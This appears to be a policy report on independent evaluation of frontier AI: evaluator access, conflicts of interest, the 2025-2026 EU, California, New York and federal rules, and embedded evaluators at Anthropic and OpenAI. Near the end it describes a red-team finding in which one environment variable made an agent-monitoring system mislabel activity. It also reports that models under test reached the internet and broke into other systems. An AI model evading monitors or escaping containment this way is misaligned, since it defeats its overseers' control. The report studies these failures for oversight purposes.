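Evaluators need different access for different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists three uses for outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method and supplying expertise. To confirm a result, an evaluator needs the same model, tools and settings that the developer used. An evaluator with an independent method needs the freedom to use other settings. A virologist who advises on a test may not need access to the model. The Forum recommends outside assessment for tests of both a model's abilities and its safeguards,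 but only "where appropriate", so the developers that fund the Forum can decide when to use it.

Giving evaluators deeper access carries security risks. A thief could copy a model's weights from an evaluator's computer, and evaluators may learn about weaknesses in a company's defences or when it plans to release its next product. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside firms caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend that companies vet evaluators, record which files they open and have them read the most sensitive documents on site. A company could exaggerate these risks to keep evaluators out, but it would find it harder to object to precautions that banks and defence contractors already use.

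Evaluators also need protection, because a developer that can watch a test can learn the questions and train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the developer cannot see the test and the evaluator cannot copy the model. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried this with specially protected chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

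### Who pays the evaluator

In most industries the company under audit pays the auditor. AEF-1 prohibits fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. If its clients all came from the twelve companies on METR's list, it would need eleven of them to stay below the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other work.

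They also want auditors to keep assessment separate from consulting. Accenture is placing evaluators inside Anthropic and has a separate contract to promote Anthropic's products. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

A company can also approach several evaluators and keep the most favourable. Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of approving a doubtful model. If the company hires all three and publishes only the best report, its chance of approval rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, even if every evaluator is honest. Brundage and colleagues would counter this with standard contracts. A public register would also help if companies had to enter each assessment before it began, because readers could then ask about any that were never published. Euro NCAP's limit on consecutive tests at one laboratory has a similar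 purpose.

A company could sue even an honest auditor over a report that made its share price fall. Evaluators are usually far poorer than the companies they assess, so they might refuse the riskiest and most important work. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They add that lawmakers would have to design this protection so that somebody remains liable if an approved model causes harm.

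People also move between evaluators and AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to work at a company may avoid upsetting it, and one who has just left a company may go easy on former colleagues. Other professions require a cooling-off period, but AI has so few experts that a long one could leave evaluators short of staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers.

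METR has been unusually open about its ties to AI companies. It accepts free use of their products but takes no other payment from them or their staff. It has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff, and that people directly involved in one of its assessments had close personal relationships with such staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. The disclosures give political opponents of AI evaluation an easy way to attack METR's findings without discussing the evidence, but such attacks would be more damaging if METR had hidden the ties and somebody discovered them.

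A common fund could remove the direct link between company and evaluator. Each developer would pay in according to its size, and an independent administrator would assign evaluators from a qualified list. A company then couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or withhold the fee from a strict one. The American audit board already relies on compulsory fees, but it spends them on supervising auditors rather than on the audits. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't depend on the audited company.

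METR takes no fees, but it still depends on companies for models, data and interviews, which they can withhold as easily as money. Pooled funding would therefore work only if companies also had to grant access on fixed terms. Otherwise, the fund's administrator could send an evaluator to a company that allowed only four days of black-box testing.

### Who revises the evaluators' rules

Evaluators wrote AEF-1, and some of them now apply it to themselves. SecureBio keeps a dated log of changes to its own practices and publishes corrections to its reports, which is more than some AI companies have done for their frameworks. But evaluators still write their own standards, as the accounting profession did until the Enron scandal, and they could lower those standards when they need work.

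Governments have started to take part. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the EU, published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, drafted a framework for testing and evaluating AI and invited public comments from 7 August to 6 October. Anyone could respond, including businesses that use evaluation reports to decide what to buy. Companies and evaluators would have had at least two months' notice of a proposed change, whereas Anthropic's rules allow a new version of its framework to take effect the day the company publishes it.

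Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body modelled on the American audit board. It would be a private nonprofit so it could pay enough to attract experts, but a government would approve its standards. It could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments would appoint its board members, many of them from outside both AI and auditing. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which published the proposal when it launched. The institute therefore has an interest in how such a system develops, though it is open about its aims.

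A permanent body could still produce checklist auditing. In Homewood and colleagues' example of five yes-or-no checks, a company could pass all five for its monitors and meetings even if its safety case was wrong. Companies also learn what a checklist rewards and put their effort there. But a standard without any checks lets a lenient auditor approve whatever it likes.

Brundage and colleagues would keep an audit's goals fixed and let its methods change. One goal might be to find out whether the safety case is still true. The auditor would choose the methods and record the plan before seeing any results, but could follow up anything unexpected. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it was hiding, as financial auditors can. To detect whether developers have trained models on its tests, SecureBio regularly compares a model's scores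 on tasks that outsiders have seen with its scores on secret tasks. If a model got 70% on the tasks outsiders had seen and 50% on the secret ones, its developer would probably have trained it on the test.

The best check on auditors is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. If two competent auditors often disagree, the standard is too vague and needs tightening. If they always agree but serious incidents keep happening at companies they have approved, the standard probably measures the wrong things. Either result would give the body in charge a reason to revise the standard that doesn't depend on the companies under review. Repeating every audit would roughly double the cost, so a supervisor might repeat one in ten, chosen at random after the first auditor has finished.

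## Laws that leave the detail to be revised, 2025 and 2026

A supervisor who wants to repeat one audit in ten needs a law that allows sending a second auditor into a company that did not ask for one. But a legislature that writes a particular test or score into a statute may need years to correct it. The lawmakers who acted in 2025 and 2026 therefore fixed a few duties in law and left other people to revise the rest. Their laws differ mainly in who makes the revisions, how often they have to act, and what an outside evaluator has to judge.

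### Broad duties first, detail later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue for starting with broad duties. A law could set a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or a rule, such as a specific protocol for testing them. Principles resemble what Kaplow called standards. Schuett and colleagues argue that lawmakers should choose between principles and rules separately for each requirement, and at three levels: the statute, an agency's regulations, and the voluntary standards of bodies such as NIST. The lower levels add detail to the higher ones.

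Lawmakers decide how detailed a requirement can be by asking how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. They decide who should write the detail by asking who has the expertise, how often the text will need updating and how hard that is, whose interests are suspect, and whether anyone above the writers can supervise them. A hacking test is poorly suited to a detailed requirement because the threat changes quickly and a good test may last only months. A list of facts that companies must report about each model is well suited to one, and Schuett and colleagues would already make it a rule.

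They recommend that lawmakers begin with broad duties, have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how companies meet them, and urgently build regulators' expertise. The regime should gain rules as good practice emerges. This recommendation rests on seven assumptions, including that safety practices are immature, that companies are best placed to invent better ones, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. If any of the seven is wrong, more rules might be better.

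The assumption that companies' interests diverge from the public's supports both the case for rules and the case for principles. A company may interpret a principle in its own favour, but it may also obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests. Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Those regulators initially knew more about reactors than the industry did, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than AI companies.

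A law that sets broad duties without close supervision in effect leaves companies to regulate themselves. The American state laws of 2025 came close to doing this, and most of the 2026 proposals try to add the missing supervision.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Fixed in the text | Who revises the rest | What an outside evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign | Duty to keep a framework and justify each model's risk | The company, after an assessment at least yearly; the EU's AI Office reviews the code every two years | The model, with two exceptions |
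| California, SB 53 | In force | Duty to publish and follow a framework | The company, after a yearly review; the state reviews key definitions yearly | Nothing compulsory |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The company; a state office can add rules | Nothing compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Minimum subjects for a framework; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | A federal official, after a yearly review; the company; licensed verifiers, for their own methods | Compliance every year; for the largest companies, also adequacy |
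| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; state criteria due in 2027 | Auditors' independence and reporting duties | A state agency, "regularly"; verifiers, for their own methods | Whatever a company hires it to judge |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, but gives little detail on how. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that fills in the detail. A company can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this in some other way.

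A company that signs must keep its safety framework up to date and "at least state-of-the-art". It must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or staff are not following it. Every update needs a version number, a date, and a log of what changed and why. The "state-of-the-art" criterion can change without being rewritten, because a framework that was good enough in 2025 may fall short once other companies do better. This partly answers the worry that a company can weaken its policy whenever it likes, since a company that copied its weakest rival would have trouble calling the result state of the art. However, nobody has yet settled who the comparison is with.

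The company also sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, a report on each model explaining why its risk is acceptable. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These are in effect validity conditions, written by the company itself. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think the explanation has been seriously undermined, for instance by an incident or a better method of testing. If it plans a change to the model that would undermine the explanation, it must update the report before users get the changed model. It must generally also update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

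News accounts disagree about whether outside evaluation is compulsory. The code requires it of signatories by default, but the AI Act itself does not. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies. A company may skip outside testing for a particular risk if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, though a new and more capable model will rarely meet that condition. It may also go ahead without outside testing if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

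The second exception could become important because there are so few evaluators. The code also asks for "adequate" time and access, and researchers have tried to define "adequate" by proposing access levels. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides what the outside evaluator's measurements mean, but the AI Office can challenge that decision.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

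California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Only the state's Attorney General can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

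The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require the company to hire any. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits starting in 2030. The bill's author removed that requirement in response to opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so compliance depends on how the framework is worded. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. An outside auditor would have had to decide which reading was right. A company can also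 rewrite the disputed sentence and publish its reason, and the law then requires it to follow the new version.

SB 53 has stricter rules for revising its own definitions. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must examine new evidence every year and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The legislature then decides. This resembles planned adaptation because one body gathers the evidence and another makes the decision. But the review covers only which companies fall under the law, and nobody has an equivalent duty to review what those companies' frameworks should contain.

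New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. More importantly, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations, so New York can add detail without passing another statute, which California cannot easily do under SB 53.

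Another bill published by the New York State Senate would require an annual report from a third-party verifier and, from 2029, allow only verifiers accredited by the office. The office would review its regulations every year to account for gaps in verification, changes in the market for verifiers and new scientific understanding of catastrophic risk. Few other texts list reasons for officials to revise the rules.

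### A legal framework beside a voluntary policy

A company can be fined for breaking a promise in its SB 53 framework, while breaking the same promise in a voluntary policy causes it some embarrassment. Lawyers will therefore advise companies to put as little as possible in the legal document and keep their more ambitious commitments elsewhere.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. An auditor who checks the company against the legal framework need not look at the voluntary policy. Anthropic could also drop a commitment from the voluntary policy without having to publish a reason under SB 53, though its own rules require it to publish changes.

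The company says its voluntary policy describes what it believes good practice should be, including where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This is a reasonable argument, because if companies could be fined for missing any goal they published, they would stop publishing goals, and they might never have written the first frameworks, which lawmakers later copied. The legal document is also not weaker in every respect, since it covers cyberattacks, for which version 3 of the voluntary policy has no threshold.

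Still, readers may assume that the law enforces the better-known document. Anthropic and any company that follows its example could prevent this by publishing a table showing whether each commitment appears in the legal framework, the voluntary policy or both. An evaluator could then say which document a finding concerns. Companies would also benefit much less from a weak framework if the law required an outsider to judge whether it was good enough.

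### The FRONTIER Act: compliance and adequacy

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the largest companies' frameworks and review them at least once a year. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members.

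A developer would be covered if it has trained a frontier model, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had "substantially complied". The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. As in California, it would also have to publish a justification for any material change to the framework.

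A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. A company with a weak framework could pass the annual audit but fail this assessment. The bill thus uses separate reviews for the two tasks that most company policies combine, though a smaller developer with a dangerous model would face only the audit.

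The IVO would report at least every six months and send its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw them. If new information, new abilities or changes to a model invalidated an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. In the earlier invented example, a better prompting method invalidated a finding on 6 July. If an IVO reached that conclusion on 10 July and used all seven days, it would report on 17 July.

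| Latest date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 17 July | The IVO reports to the company and the Under Secretary |
| 24 July | The company tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
| 31 July | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
| 7 August | The company sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary |

The company could keep selling the model throughout these four weeks. If the IVO thought a catastrophe might be imminent, it would have to refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's use or development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

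The bill is weaker in less urgent cases. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for a company that fails to hire an IVO, refuses it access or does not respond to its report. The company has to describe the action it "intends to take", but the listed penalties do not cover a company that explains why it will do nothing. The Under Secretary would have to specify by regulation when corrective action is mandatory, and the bill's effect in these cases would depend heavily on those rules.

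### Methods that can lose a verifier its licence

An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own tests and measures, and explain how it would update them as models change. The Under Secretary would then decide whether the plan was adequate. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets work the same way.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if technology had made its methods obsolete. No other law or bill discussed here addresses obsolete methods so directly. An IVO would also lose its licence for departing from its approved plan, but only if the departure seriously impaired its work, so it could presumably replace an outdated test with a better one without waiting for permission. That avoids the problem under FIPS 140, where a repaired product can lose its certificate. It also suits the pace of AI better than yearly revision by an official, since models' time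 horizons grow almost sevenfold in a year at the rate METR measured after its January revision.

An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company failed to carry out. This would give it a strong reason to report faults, but officials would still need a way to discover the failure before a catastrophe revealed it. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. The supervisor in the previous section lacked the power to require such a second audit. The bill also lets panels of experts advise on licences.

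### A fixed criterion that still moves

Behind all this is one criterion. A model meets it if the safeguards are adequate to ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Few AI laws state an accepted level of risk at all, so this is progress, but the level is not constant. If *B* is the value of the benefits, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, a simple reading of the definition is

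*p* × *L* < *B*

As an invented example, suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The company could then accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 2%. If the next model is worth $60 billion a year, the company could accept 6%, even if nobody had amended the law or asked the people who would bear the risk. Benefits are also easier to overestimate than catastrophes, and the company has most of the data on them. The Under Secretary could limit this by regulation, for instance by capping *p* regardless of the benefits. Koessler and colleagues' advice to state the accepted risk beforehand would still apply.

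The bill has a similar flaw in its coverage. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires the Under Secretary to review that figure at least every two years in light of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But the Under Secretary may only raise the figure, and greater efficiency is often a reason to lower it. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations with about 0.7 × 10²⁶, and the new model would fall outside the definition. Lowering the figure would take another Act of Congress. The sponsors presumably wanted to protect small companies from creeping regulation, but the revenue and spending limits already provide most of that protection.

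The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of the kind of statute this provision targets. If the federal rules went out of date, states could no longer add their own requirements in these areas to make up for it.

None of this is law. The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no later action as of early September. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The White House issued a voluntary document in September. Officials can revise it without a vote, and companies can stop following it just as easily.

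### California decides who may audit

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any company to hire one.

The first, SB 813, lets an auditor apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become a designated IVO. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, as they do under the federal bill. The agency will judge the applicants' expertise and independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. Every year, it must report its methods, funding and governance changes to the agency and legislature.

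The agency must "regularly" review its criteria and revise them to reflect new technology and better practice. The law sets no interval, and McCray and colleagues' experience with promised reviews suggests that this is a mistake. Working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, who are likely to notice a criterion that favours one company.

SB 813 sets no outcome for the private verifiers to achieve, although the theory of regulatory markets depends on one. An earlier version analysed by the California Assembly had a state commission and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but both were later removed. Once the agency has decided who is competent to judge safety, each IVO will decide for itself what counts as safe enough, so two of them could apply different thresholds to the same model and both keep their designation. The agency's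 procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of failings such as conflicts of interest, misstatements and poor security, but the law, unlike the federal bill, does not mention obsolete methods.

The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California to register from 1 January 2029. A legal summary on Mondaq lists the main conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe its limits, and auditors must keep their records for ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks these rules.

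An audit is covered if it examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a company followed its SB 53 framework, but not measuring whether a model can hack a power grid. Evaluators that only test models may therefore never need to register. They can still seek designation as IVOs, which does not require auditing legal compliance.

### What an audit is worth in court

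These laws give companies one legal reason to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's summary calls the meaning unclear and suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The wording requires only that an audit was performed, not that the company passed it. A company could therefore cite an audit it commissioned even if it ignored the warnings, although the injured person could use those warnings against it. Companies might respond by asking for narrow audits that are unlikely to find much.

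A changing standard makes it harder for a court to decide how much weight to give an audit. Suppose an independent verification organization audits a company in March 2029, the agency tightens its criteria in June, and a model causes harm in October. The audit was sound under the March criteria, and it would be unfair to call the company careless for not predicting the new ones. But from June the company knew that experts considered the old criteria too weak. A court should give the audit less weight for each month in which the company could have updated it but didn't. The court can do this only if the audit report states the version of the standard, the date, and the conditions on which the conclusion depended.

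### The governor's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them sooner. SB 813 had given it until 1 January 2028 to publish the requirements for IVOs, and the order moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, key work on the auditor registry is due by 1 December 2027. Mondaq's summary gives both May and December for the registry, but December fits its list of deadlines and Asianet Newsable's account.

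The order also called for state officials and outside experts to recommend stronger laws by 16 November. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, one idea under review was an emergency shutoff, which had appeared in SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The recommendations appeared in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates to 16 November. The governor's office announced the report two days later. The four outside experts included Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets.

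The report proposes much of what SB 813 lacks. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests, assess the largest developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that independent testing would cover training and development as well as release. The state could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

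CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel would have the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the work continues. Assignment would stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator and make it harder for them to shop around among IVOs with different ideas of what is safe.

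Under the proposed shutdown power, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each emergency order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, much as air-crash investigators do. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, so the office would also have more near misses to study.

The recommendations bind nobody until the legislature acts, and legislators return on 7 December.

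### Objections

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objects to fragmented requirements. A developer could face one set of auditors in California, another in New York and a third under the EU code, each judging its framework differently. The fees would matter little to a company that spends billions on computing, but the same few specialists would have to spend their time writing three reports on one model. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and, where practicable, to accept reports written for similar requirements. A single federal law would be simpler, but it would depend on one official to keep it current. When several authorities revise their requirements separately, a company that gets one set weakened still has to meet the others.

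There may also be too few verifiers. The federal bill allows for this by starting the largest companies' duty to hire an IVO one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The duty never begins if no organisation qualifies, but licensing even one small IVO would start the deadline for all of these companies at once, and the queues could resemble those for encryption modules. The bill lets IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment and requires Congress's auditors to report on the market each year, which should help. But a deadline based on the total capacity of licensed IVOs would be better.

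Cost may keep new organisations out. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole audit at the lowest assurance level. An evaluator could not have done the work without free use of the models, but accepting it makes the evaluator depend on the company it is investigating. Lawmakers could require developers to provide this computing power on fixed terms, as they already propose to do with access to records.

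Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues for review by the government itself. Public testers do not need to please a client, can see classified intelligence about attackers, and answer to elected officials for the risk they accept. The British and American institutes have shown that governments can recruit people able to do the work. But a government may want a model for its own intelligence services or to compete with China, and a new administration can cut an institute's staff or change its purpose. Schuett and colleagues want regulators eventually to be able to assess safety cases without outside help, while still using third parties where that makes sense. That seems the best answer, because officials need to be able to repeat at least some of an IVO's tests to tell whether its methods are obsolete.

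The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

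The federal bill does fairly well on the first of these measures, since it covers models that companies use internally as well as those they release. But it counts only harm from a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that helped criminals commit 1,000 separate $5 million frauds would do $5 billion of damage without any one fraud reaching the threshold. AB 1405 does better on harms short of a catastrophe, because its rules for auditors apply whichever state law the audit concerns.

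Legal protection for companies and their auditors is the hardest part to judge. SB 813 gives companies something to cite in court before California has decided what an IVO must look for. The federal bill would make IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless an injured person, or the family of someone killed, could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Evaluators need some protection, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But credit rating agencies had similar protection before 2008, and it left them with little to fear from issuing careless ratings. An IVO could still lose its licence, so the public's protection would depend on an Under Secretary being willing to revoke it, possibly when only two or three other IVOs could take over its clients.

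## Autumn 2026: evaluators inside the companies, and what happens to findings

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, although no American law required it. Over the summer the public had learned that models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Evaluators had mostly tested models remotely before release, so they had seen little of the monitoring and containment that failed.

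*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls the new arrangement an embedded assessment. Evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and usually sit in the company's offices. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers have long had on-site inspectors, but those inspectors, unlike the AI evaluators, have a legal right to be there.

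### Two pilots and a promise

METR had already tried this twice. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw would be hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

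In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the infrastructure. They also had so many records to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Scripps News reports that he also proposed placing outside evaluators in the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day. Later that month, executives of six companies made another voluntary pledge, signing a White House document that committed them to work with "an independent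 external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported.

Anthropic also announced in September that it was working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the work includes testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended. A large consultancy can supply staff that a small nonprofit cannot, but Accenture's contract to promote Anthropic's products gives readers more reason to want someone else to confirm its findings. In mid-October, Accenture's access was still more limited than METR's.

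### Anthropic's three tiers

The September promises did not settle who would control what evaluators published. In the week of the agreement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

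| Tier | Access | Permission to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needed | Anthropic can hold back the whole report |
| Middle | More information | Not needed | Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object in public |
| Top | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Not needed | As in the middle tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, and Anthropic can ask METR to remove only these three kinds of information from a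 report. METR may say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the material.

These terms are much better than the ones METR had in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review of the risk report. But the exclusion of customer data probably prevents METR from sampling how models behave in ordinary use, which is one of the few ways to find out whether they behave differently in tests.

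SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

### OpenAI and the three dismissals

OpenAI has opened some of its internal systems as well. METR's *Updates* page for 22 October describes a test in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The test resembles METR's March pilot at Anthropic more than the standing team Anthropic has since accepted.

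Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, gives both sides.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the company had told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her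 for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. All three feared that former colleagues would be afraid to speak, and Balesni and Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR.

OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent to its safety leadership, including the recommendation to continue working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

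The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right. An employer can have good grounds for dismissal that it cannot publish, and a company that wanted to discourage contact with evaluators would probably give a similar explanation. In either case, employees will tell evaluators less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired, and METR's reviews have relied on employees to confirm or correct what the company says. OpenAI could reduce the damage by listing in writing what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission, and by allowing the private interviews that METR proposed. The list would also protect the company, because staff would have no excuse for going beyond it.

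### How a permanent evaluator can follow a changing standard

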